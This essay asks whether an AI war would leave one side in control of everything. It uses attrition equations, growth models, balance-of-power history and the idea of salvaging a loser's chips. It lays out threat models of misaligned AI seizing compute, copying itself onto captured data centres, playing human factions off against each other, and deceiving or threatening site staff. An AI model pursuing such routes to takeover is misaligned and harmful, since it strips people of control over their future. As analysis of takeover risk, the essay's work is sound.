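# Can an AI War Be Kept from Leaving One Side in Control of Everything?

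## What is an AI war, and what would it mean for one side to win everything?

An AI war is a violent or cyber conflict in which AI systems do most of the fighting or planning. The systems may serve people, as a drone fleet under an army's command does, or they may pursue goals of their own. Armies have been moving toward AI warfare for some years. The US Department of Defense's Replicator Initiative, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones and similar machines.

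Some people who worry about AI taking power from humanity hope that competing AI systems will check one another, so that no company, government or machine can take over. A war could end that competition. If one side defeats the others and takes control of their machines, there may be nobody left who can oppose it.

In 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk were launching OpenAI, Altman said that humanity can contain a Dr. Evil because most humans are good, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Elektor, an electronics magazine, reprinted the remarks. An essay on the website of Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre, bases the same hope on rivalry between lawyers, businesses and scientists, arguing that nothing else has ever tamed human predators. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no party,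 including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Barak credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents, but concedes that the trend in AI is toward concentration, since systems are growing larger and more expensive and few parties can afford them.

These analogies with human institutions don't explain how AIs would check one another. The AI researcher Beren Millidge offers an explanation in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). If attack is no easier than defence, and a large enough share of AIs are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intended, the others can contain a single rogue AI and shut it down, much as societies live with a certain number of criminals. Millidge also argues that coalitions can hold back a leading AI. An AI with a small lead may be able to beat any one rival but not several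 at once, and the rivals can see this as well as the leader can. Millidge takes the pattern from multiplayer strategy games, where players regularly gang up on whoever is ahead. This is weak evidence about a real war because, as Millidge notes, players communicate instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical empires communicated badly and wanted other things too.

"AI War seems unlikely to prevent AI Doom" set out the reply to this hope in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Its author had not seen anyone spell out the argument about salvaging GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Salvage here means taking over a defeated side's chips, data centres, factories or models and using them. The author had cut the argument from a much larger work, and said that it rested on "oddly specific assumptions", made more sense inside a broader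 case about AI risk, and felt "kind of obvious".

Few of the replies dealt with salvage, but some are relevant to what a war would settle. One commenter expected an AI war to become a fight between two blocs, an idea they traced to the novelist Stanisław Lem in 1959, and thought the war would make suffering on a vast scale more likely. The author asked what alternative they had in mind, since a war would surely be better than a single ruler bent on causing suffering. The commenter answered that the war would end with a single ruler anyway, so its harms would be added to whatever the ruler did afterwards. Their disagreement depends on whether a war would really end with a single ruler.

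A forum post and a handful of comments don't provide much information, and little else addresses the exact question. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related subjects, such as AI takeover, relations between nuclear powers and older wars of conquest.

### What there is to win

Compute is the stock of chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. The difference is important in a war because a thief can easily copy weights while the owner keeps the original, whereas a data centre has only one holder at a time. A new holder who gets past the data centre's locks could use it to run a different model.

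A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It depends on compute as much as any company does, because model weights do nothing until a chip runs them. A misaligned AI that wanted to grow, or just to survive, would have the same reasons a state has to want an enemy's data centres.

The word for the outcome people fear, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any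 human). Even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else might qualify. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

A singleton need not be a tyranny, and Bostrom sees advantages in one, including an end to arms races. In a divided world, though, other states can overtake a badly run country or intervene in it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to better societies abroad. The danger of a bad singleton is that none of these remedies would be available, because no society would exist outside it.

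Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the other main term, "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

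### Winning a war and keeping control

A side has won a war when its opponents can no longer fight. Lasting control also requires that everyone else, including those who stayed out of the war and those who have not yet built anything dangerous, remain unable to challenge the winner for as long as it wants to rule.

Writers do not always distinguish a decisive strategic advantage from lasting control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Under Bostrom's definition, a state could hold a decisive strategic advantage for a year, leave it unused and lose it. Bostrom's definition is more useful for thinking about a war, because it lets us ask what happens between victory and permanent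 rule.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, shows how far apart the steps can be. Several commenters argued over this case in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's concept that Katja Grace (2014) opened. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another commenter doubted this, because the Soviet Union had a good air force and had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities, the commenter argued, might only have spurred it to overrun the rest of Europe. A third pointed out that a government facing even odds of supremacy and destruction would probably decline the gamble. Grace added that even if the United States had dominated the world, a small group within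 it would have struggled to do the same.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system. People dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might accept that bet. Captured chips could also add directly to the captor's strength, whereas an atomic bomb destroys what it hits and doesn't help the attacker make more bombs.

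The same commenters also debated the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a small force did win and its country ruled for centuries. Fox considered the victories of Cortés and Pizarro clear cases of a decisive advantage, because a few hundred men had twice defeated an empire of millions. Others objected that disease was responsible for much of the Spaniards' success, and that local rebels joined them in large numbers, wrongly assuming they would keep a privileged position afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought the objection missed the point, because an AI could also rise by backing one human faction against another. The rebels helped remove the power that might have held the Spaniards back. If Kokotajlo is right that an AI could gain power in a similar way, the number of parties at the start of a war is a poor guide to how many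 will be able to resist at the end.

A winner that wanted to make its position permanent could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes. Bostrom likewise expects that a leader could keep others from catching up, and that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton stable for ever. Patell and Guest say it is unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, partly because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. A rival state might also expect the advantage to be temporary, because it would catch up in AI or gain some other strength. A war may also end with no side in control, since destroying an enemy is easier than ruling the world. For example, an AI could wipe out itself along with its opponents.

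### Who is fighting, and why it matters to people

Whether dividing power makes people safer depends on who holds each share. The answer is quite different in each of three cases: states fighting each other using AI that obeys them, misaligned AIs fighting each other, and a misaligned AI fighting AI that is loyal to people.

In a war between states, the winner is a government, or whoever commands its AI. The case for dividing power is strongest here, because the protections Bostrom lists all depend on more than one state existing. Patell and Guest call the extreme danger "trampling", in which a state uses its lead to threaten another country's survival. A rival that feared trampling could start a war by striking before the lead became decisive.

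Not everyone accepts that division is safer, even here. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 LessWrong post, puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one person gains secure control of an obedient superintelligent AI. It argues that most people are more kind than cruel, and that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder over time. No ruler has ever been in that position, so the estimate rests on general psychology, and its author admits to being very uncertain. One commenter replied that powerful people have always been willing to do great harm for small gains, and that being safe would not change this.

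The post's other argument does not assume a kind ruler, and it is harder to dismiss. Older balances of power held between parties whose means of attack changed slowly. If many people each command an AI that can invent new weapons and build a better AI, the means of attack keep changing, and whoever strikes first may win. Dividing power in this way might therefore protect people only until someone found the right weapon. The author considers solutions, such as encrypted monitoring that no single party controls, but does not find them convincing yet.

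Most of the case for division fails when misaligned AIs fight each other, because a balance between them protects the AIs and not people. A reply to the 2025 post argues that if the AIs people put in charge of their defence are misaligned, "what they will be defending are their misaligned values and goals". The post's author agreed that this fitted the argument, and added that it did not require superintelligence. The AIs might also make a deal with one another that leaves people worse off. A long stalemate could also be bad for people. Millidge warns in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that competition among many AIs favours those that put all their resources into their own growth over those that leave some for humans. At best, division between such AIs gives people time, and they would need some way to use it.

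Altman's hope applies to the remaining setting, in which loyal AIs oppose a misaligned one. Division protects people here as long as the loyal side stays strong enough to hold its enemy off. But most people would want the loyal side to win outright, and a method that prevents any side from winning everything would prevent that too. Millidge notices the same difficulty in safety work generally, where precautions that stop a misaligned AI from harming people can also stop an aligned AI from removing the misaligned one. Whether preventing the loyal side's victory is a loss depends partly on whom the AI is loyal to. If it obeys a single general, its victory raises the same worries as the victory of a state.

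A war may also start in one setting and shift to another. Two governments could fight each other using AI systems that both believe are obedient. The same reply to the 2025 post compares relying on such a system to "putting a new emergency leadership in charge of your entire national life", rather than to running an antivirus program. If a government's AI has goals of its own, the government may not find out until the AI has beaten the enemy or reached an understanding with it.

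Proposals for keeping a war from ending in a singleton act at different stages. Defence means making people, networks and data centres so hard to attack that no side can win outright. Salvage denial means destroying, locking or erasing a losing side's assets so that the winner cannot use them. Delay means setting back the winner's rebuilding or AI progress long enough for others to recover. It depends on someone being able to oppose the winner afterwards, either a third party that stayed out of the war or enough survivors from the losing sides.

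## Why might the winner end up with everything?

A side that narrowly wins an AI war could end up with everything for two main reasons. Fighting can turn a modest advantage in numbers into a large one, and a winner that recovers quickly may then grow faster than everyone who is left. However, war uses up weapons, factories and data centres on both sides, so a narrow winner might be too weak afterwards to control anyone else.

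### How a small advantage grows in battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out equations for how two armies wear each other down. Lanchester's square law applies when every unit can aim at any enemy unit, as soldiers with rifles can. A side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −kB

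dB/dt = −kA

A and B are the numbers of units the two sides have left, and k is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, which is the same for both sides if their weapons are equal. Multiplying the top equation by A and the bottom one by B makes the right-hand sides identical. A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes.

Suppose 100 units fight 80. The difference between the squares of the two sides' sizes is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600, and it stays the same throughout the fight. When the smaller side has no units left, the larger side has 60, the square root of 3,600. It has destroyed 80 units and lost 40.

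The larger side's advantage grows during the battle because the smaller side's fire weakens faster. Suppose 100 units fight 80, and each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per day. On the first day the larger side loses 8 units and the smaller side loses 10, which leaves 92 against 70. Two days later it is 79 against 52. The larger side began with 1.25 times as many units and now has 1.5 times as many.

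The winner loses many more units under Lanchester's linear law. This law fits older kinds of combat, where soldiers fight one-on-one and those at the back wait their turn. Equally good fighters win equally many duels, so both sides lose the same number, and 100 against 80 ends with 20 survivors. The law also holds if both sides fire blindly into an area. A side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing and how many of its own units are in the area. Both sides lose units at the same rate, kAB, so the difference A − B stays at 20.

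Under the square law, a strong side also loses fewer units if it fights its opponents one at a time. Suppose the 80 units belong to two allies with 40 each, and the side with 100 fights them separately. It has about 92 units left after the first battle and 82 after the second, compared with 60 if the allies had combined. Under the linear law it ends with 20 either way. Millidge's hope that a coalition of weaker AIs could hold back a leading one therefore depends on the members fighting at the same time, at least if the war resembles the square law.

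Better weapons also make up for smaller numbers more easily under the linear law. A side with half as many units as its enemy needs weapons four times as effective to force a draw under the square law, but only twice as effective under the linear law. A smarter AI with less hardware would therefore have a better chance in a war that follows the linear law.

It isn't obvious which law would suit an AI war. A drone swarm in which any drone can attack any target comes close to the square law's assumptions, while attacks through a few guarded network connections are more like a series of duels. Missile warfare fits neither law. In 1995, Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of it in which each warship fires missiles and also shoots some down. If every ship in the example fires one missile and can stop one, all 80 of the smaller fleet's missiles fail in the first round,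 while 20 of the larger fleet's 100 get through. If one hit sinks a ship, the larger fleet wins in three rounds without losing any ships. But if each ship could stop 1.25 missiles, no ship on either side would sink. Depending on how the weapons work, the winner of the same contest keeps 20, 60 or all 100 of its units, or there is no winner.

### What real battles look like

In 1954, Engel found that the square law matched the losses at Iwo Jima. Modellers have widely used it as the default for large modern battles since, but it has done badly in later tests. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole of that Second World War campaign, including air sorties, and concluded that neither the square law nor the linear law fits.

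*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily data and also tested a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own size. None of the laws fitted particularly well, and none consistently did better than the others. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical data that the institute had compiled, eight of them by outsiders. None of the tests established the square law, and the linear law did little better.

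Lucas and Turkes point out that with suitable coefficients, any of the laws will describe a past battle about equally well. But the choice of law greatly affects a forecast. Under the logarithmic law, two sides with equal loss rates shrink in proportion, so 100 against 80 becomes 50 against 40, and a numerical advantage alone never decides the battle.

The 60 survivors are therefore only one possible outcome. The tests also come from wars between human armies, which usually retreat or surrender well before they have lost their last unit. AI systems would not panic or tire, which might bring a war closer to the fight to the finish in the equations. But they might also foresee the result and surrender early.

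Compute can replace soldiers in these equations, but only as a rough measure of fighting strength. Chips help a side plan, design weapons and find flaws in enemy software, but a side with more of them may still run short of drones, ammunition or electricity. A better model can also get more out of the same chips. Losses in a cyberwar may have little to do with numbers, since one undiscovered flaw could disable thousands of enemy machines at once or none at all.

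The most serious problem with expecting battle alone to produce a single ruler is that fighting weakens the winner against everyone who stayed out. Even if the square law held exactly, the winner would have only 60 of its 100 units left, and a bystander with 70 could defeat it. To end up with everything, the winner would have to use the loser's machines or outgrow the bystanders.

### Growing faster than everyone else

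A country might come to dominate the world through economic growth alone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

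In recent history, most economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

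The simplest version of the argument makes each economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If Y is output, then dY/dt = kY², and the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. Suppose a leader produces 60 percent of world output and everyone else, trading as one bloc, produces 40 percent. If k is 0.001, the leader starts out growing at 6 percent a year and the rest at 4 percent.

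| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

Most of the change comes right at the end, when the leader's output is doubling in less than three weeks. The equation can't hold for ever, because it gives infinite output after 16 years and eight months. Growth has to level off at some physical limit, and the leader's share depends on how high that limit is. If growth levelled off in year 15, when the leader's output was doubling about every 14 months, its share would stop at 86 percent. On this argument, the leader reaches 99 percent only if growth becomes very fast. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

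A leader that reached the limit would also stop pulling ahead, and others could catch up. Davidson suggests it could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that held 90 percent of the rest would be very hard to overtake. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, especially if others saw what was happening.

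The example treats everyone else as a single bloc because countries that trade with one another grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country in it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or alliance therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could raise the United States above half, much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share, and that the United States and its allies together are already above it. A war might raise the winner's share above half sooner by destroying its rivals' output, provided it did not ruin the winner's own economy.

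Davidson doubts that needing foreign goods would stop a leader from ending up with everything. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if output fell by the same proportion everywhere, the leader would keep its share of the total, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade, which would give it a strong position in negotiations.

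The members of an alliance could also turn on one another. If 51 out of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresaw this might prefer never to start the process. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country has a government to stop it from splitting. The copies of an AI may also stay united if they all want the same thing.

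### Would rivals copy the leader?

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by adopting and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, one graph of how performance rose with computing time gave competitors a useful clue. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers of an AI they pay to use, and take apart a chip or robot they have bought.

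The leading country's companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. An American AI could tell German workers how to convert existing factories to make robots, and both sides would profit. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to be there too. To stop this, the US government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable business.

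Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it accepted slower growth for a while and made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. An alliance of democracies might outgrow authoritarian countries this way, or authoritarian countries might outgrow democracies. A small group that had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and economy might also do it. A misaligned AI that had won a war might find it easier still, because it would face no lobbying from exporters who wanted to sell the technology abroad.

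Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in an online exchange with Davidson, arguing that a leader far enough ahead would hardly need to try. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If AI made a country progress 100 times faster than normal, rivals would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Secrets would also be easier to keep. People can talk or take bribes, but if AI systems did all the research, no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team.

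Davidson replied that copying should speed up too. Goods would move around the world faster, companies would adopt new products faster, and AI could help copy technologies as well as invent them. Someone who copies starts with more clues than the inventor had, so it is hard to see why AI would speed up invention more than copying. Davidson agreed that spying would become much harder, but thought that spies and hackers account for only a small part of how technology spreads.

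Kokotajlo was imagining superintelligent AI against unaided humans, while Davidson assumed that both sides would have good AI because American and Chinese companies would compete to sell it. Kokotajlo answered that an AI six months behind would be of little use during an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Davidson largely accepted this, estimating that at such a pace a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster, and that Germany might well be too slow to catch up.

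Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how quickly the leader could build up robot industry. Davidson expects software progress to slow down eventually, and the laggards to then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robot industry took many more years, the laggards would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the robots to arrive quickly enough that the leader would already hold more than half of the world's useful machinery. Both agreed that a leader who reached that share within about six months of the slowdown could outgrow everyone else.

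Forethought's essay includes a calculation that shows how fast a single company would have to grow to own more than the rest of the world. If a company had $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. With a doubling time of one year, Davidson's earlier estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have less than $2 trillion after the same nine months. Davidson now considers faster doubling more plausible than he did then.

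Kokotajlo also thought that even a small country, such as Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead. At 100 times the normal pace, six months would bring 50 years of progress in weapons. He later changed the example because he realized that a United States with more than ten times Israel's compute would probably catch up quickly. He had also assumed that nobody would attack the leader or cut off its trade. A country that had just won an AI war might have less to fear from an attack, but the remaining countries would have good reason to stop trading with it.

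Much would depend on what AI those countries still had. If the war had destroyed every advanced AI except the winner's, the bystanders would be in nearly the same position as Kokotajlo's unaided humans. If one of them still had a system nearly as good as the winner's, Davidson's reply would be more convincing.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, uses an economic model to show which assumptions determine whether a leader's advantage grows or fades. The model gives a leading bloc a head start of 3 to 24 months over a trailing bloc, then tracks the gaps between them over 20 years in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are equal.

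When hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the outcome. With x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, they are

dx/dt = px + bz

dz/dt = rx + qz

The number p measures how a lead in technology affects its own growth. If p is negative, rivals catch up by copying. If p is positive, better AI helps the leader build even better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The number q measures the same effect for a lead in deployment, and it is always negative in Sytsma's model. The other two numbers link the technology and deployment gaps. b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and r measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

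The lead fades only if p + q is less than zero and pq is greater than br, so a lead can become permanent without an intelligence explosion. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the catch-up terms p and q are both −0.2, which means that rivals catch up quickly in both technology and deployment. But the feedback terms b and r are both 0.9. The lead grows because pq is only 0.04, while br is 0.81.

A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which can limit its lead. But the leader's extra income also pays for more data centres, and if it reinvests enough, the shortage holds back its rival instead. Capturing data centres in a war would presumably have a similar effect, although Sytsma does not model a war.

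| What varies | Range | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a technology lead on its own growth (p) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Above zero, the lead usually feeds itself |
| Learning from wide use (b) | 0 to 1 | Can make a lead permanent if r is also high |
| Wider use because of better AI (r) | 0 to 1 | Can make a lead permanent if b is also high |
| Reinvestment of income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Can make a lead permanent when hardware is scarce |
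| Head start | 3 to 24 months | Makes the gap larger, but hardly changes whether it grows |
| Speed of investment | Fast or slow | Mostly changes how soon the gap becomes extreme |

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. The blocs converged in about 20 to 24 percent of them. In another 39 to 62 percent, the leader ended with at least 100 times its rival's income. To get that far ahead in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than its rival every year. In the rest, the gap was growing but still small after 20 years, with the leader on average 30 percent richer.

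An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the feedback between learning and wider use drove two. The runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer. If Sytsma's numbers are roughly right, bystanders would have years to act, whereas Kokotajlo is thinking about months.

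These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the variables, so they are not the probability that one side will dominate. The variable that matters most, p, was positive in most runs because five eighths of its range is above zero. Sytsma based the top of that range on estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, then assumed that half of the gain would matter and that a quarter of it would stay with the leader. There are no data for b and r, so Sytsma let them vary from zero to one. With plentiful hardware, an average draw of both gives a product of 0.25, while the product of p and q can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative. Most combinations therefore favour a growing lead from the outset.

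The size of a lead does not determine whether it lasts, and this is the point that applies best to the aftermath of a war. Suppose the winner's technology is 100 times as good as anyone else's, but copying halves the logarithm of the gap every five years, a rate within Sytsma's range. If nothing else affects the lead, it falls to tenfold after five years and to about threefold after ten. Even a victory that large would not be permanent unless the winner used the time to prevent others from catching up.

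Sytsma also tested what a rival could do after falling behind by a factor of five. The strongest policy slowed both the leader's research and its hardware expansion. Without an intelligence explosion, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it worked in only 12 percent, rising to about 25 percent if the rival acted early. A weaker policy, which mainly kept the leader's products out of other markets, worked in 19 percent of such runs without an intelligence explosion and 1 percent with one.

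The model leaves out fighting, alliances and misaligned AI, and it has only two blocs, so there is no bystander. In the model, rivals also try no harder to catch up when they are far behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, the gap could be very large but finite instead of growing forever. A 100-fold gap also doesn't mean that the leader can force others to do anything. Sytsma treats that as a separate question, which depends on politics and deterrence. The winner of an AI war would have shown that it can use force against at least one opponent, but it might not have the economic lead.

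### How often one power has come to dominate

All this would matter less if weaker powers reliably united against a strong one. According to balance-of-power theory, one of the most influential ideas in the study of international relations, states join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them, so none dominates for good. Nearly all the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe and from the whole world in the 20th and 21st centuries. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested the theory in other places and periods.

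A book by the same group, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), collects eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In these cases, they write, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". We can't infer from eight cases how likely one power is to dominate in a new situation, but they do show that we can't take a balance for granted.

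Other scholars have accepted much of this. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon reviews several books on the subject and finds mounting evidence against balance-of-power theory, although a weak version might survive. Nexon explains in a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva), that the weak version still holds that states compete for power but no longer predicts how the competition ends.

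Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why states may fail to unite against a rising power. Resisting it benefits everyone, so each state is tempted to leave the effort to others. States often can't tell which of several ambitious neighbours is the real danger, and by weakening one they may help another. A rising power can also offer some of them a share of the gains, then turn on them later. In farming societies, land was the source of wealth and armies, so each conquest made the next one easier.

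Several of these problems could be as bad in an AI war, or worse. If captured compute adds to the winner's strength as land did, the winner's gains from conquest would again make up for its losses. It may be even harder to judge which AI is the most dangerous, since progress inside a data centre is harder to see than a marching army. Distance used to protect states because armies weakened as they moved away from home, but a cyberattack doesn't weaken with distance. On the other hand, AI systems might communicate faster than ancient kings did and find it easier to keep their promises to one another.

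Some of what kept older systems balanced may be missing in an AI war. Europe's balance survived partly because new powers such as Russia and the United States entered from the edges. A worldwide system has no comparable outsiders, although a country or company that had not yet built advanced AI might play a similar part. Conquered peoples also rebelled, which made empires harder to hold. A winner that could replace the models running in captured data centres would not face rebellion there.

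Domination in these studies also means much less than a singleton. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated if one state has military and political control over most of it. Rome meets that standard, even though it bordered German tribes and the powerful Parthian Empire. No ancient empire could reach everyone who might later challenge it.

Domination did not last for ever either. Assyria controlled most of the Middle East in the seventh century BCE but had fallen by the end of the century. Empires could break up from within, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* suggests that a state that wins an AI race might not stay stable either. Neighbours also tended to copy a dominant state's weapons and methods and eventually use them against it. The winner of an AI war would face the same danger if Davidson is right about copying, but much less of it if Kokotajlo is right.

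## Could the winner put the loser's hardware to use?

According to the salvage argument, a weakened winner, like the one left with 60 units and facing a bystander with 70, might recover by using the loser's hardware. AI chips run whatever model their owner loads onto them, so an AI that captures a data centre can delete the model running there and load a copy of itself. The copy needs no training and has all the skills of the original. The winner can therefore add part of the loser's strength to what is left of its own, which an army can't do with the enemy soldiers it kills. This improves its chances in the next war. Winning that war brings in more chips, and if nothing interrupts the process, one AI ends up running on everybody's hardware.

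### How much salvage is enough?

The salvage fraction is the share of the loser's pre-war strength that the winner can put to use after the war. If the winner in the example salvages a fraction s of the loser's 80 units, it ends up with 60 + 80s. It must salvage an eighth of those units to match the bystander's 70, and half to get back to the 100 it started with. Under Lanchester's linear law, which leaves the winner with only 20 units, it would need to salvage five eighths to match the bystander.

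Now suppose that the winner goes on to fight more opponents with 80 units each, one at a time, and salvages the same fraction after every war. Under the square law, its strength changes like this:

| Salvage fraction | After the first war | After the second war | After the third war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | Defeated | – |
| 25% | 80 | Both sides wiped out | – |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 120 | 149 | 186 |
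| 100% | 140 | 195 | 258 |

The winner here has to salvage more than 50 percent of the loser's hardware to come out of each war stronger. If it salvages less, each war leaves it weaker until somebody stops it. The break-even point rises when the sides are closer in strength, from about 21 percent against opponents with 40 units each to about 72 percent against opponents with 95.

Real battles don't follow the square law closely, so these thresholds are only illustrations. The example also favours the winner by assuming that it finishes salvaging before the next war begins and that its remaining opponents fight it one at a time. Bystanders who understood the argument would have good reason to attack while the captured chips were still switched off.

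### What the winner could capture

A captured chip is useless without electricity, cooling and a network connection. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an analysis by the technology policy researcher Mihir Kshirsagar, points out that these needs limit who can use second-hand chips even in peacetime, since few buyers have the infrastructure and expertise. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running a fifth of them would take about 2 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. The winner would do better to capture whole data centres with their cooling plants and grid connections, but it would still depend on whoever kept the power stations running.

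The chips also come from several makers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Software tuned for one maker's chips often runs badly on another's until programmers adapt it. An AI capable of winning a war could probably do most of that work itself, so incompatible software would likely delay it less than a shortage of electricity would.

Captured weapons and robots may be less useful than they look. The military law researcher Samuel White notes in *From War Booty to War Learning* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that a captured machine may hold only a fraction of the capability that made it effective. Many military AI systems rely on models running in distant data centres and on data that their owners keep updating. A winner that captured a thousand drones might therefore get little more than the airframes. It could get many working models from a command server, even if it captured no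 weapons.

White thinks that capturing a model is more like acquiring an army's experience than its equipment. A captured tank stays much the same, but the winner can retrain a captured model on new data or build it into quite different weapons, so its military value may grow after capture. If the winner's own AI is better, the captured model's general skills are of little use, but the winner might still want what the model had learned from data the winner never saw, such as how to run the loser's factories. The winner would have to be careful, though, because a captured AI with its own goals might keep pursuing them.

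International law would slow a victorious state more than a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to follow the rules on private property or weapons review. White concludes that existing rules are broad enough to let a state capture and use much of an enemy's military AI. But the 1907 Hague Regulations treat private property differently from military property, and private companies own most large AI data centres. A state that retrained a captured model might also have to review it as a new weapon before using it.

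### Cyberattack or bombardment

A cyber victory could leave the most to salvage. An AI that wins by breaking into its rival's machines already controls them when the war ends, so the salvage fraction could be close to 100 percent. But controlling a machine through a network is less secure than holding the building it stands in, because people at the site can cut the power. An AI with no soldiers or robots there would have to persuade, pay, threaten or deceive them into keeping the machines on. The losing side might also wreck its own hardware once it saw it was losing.

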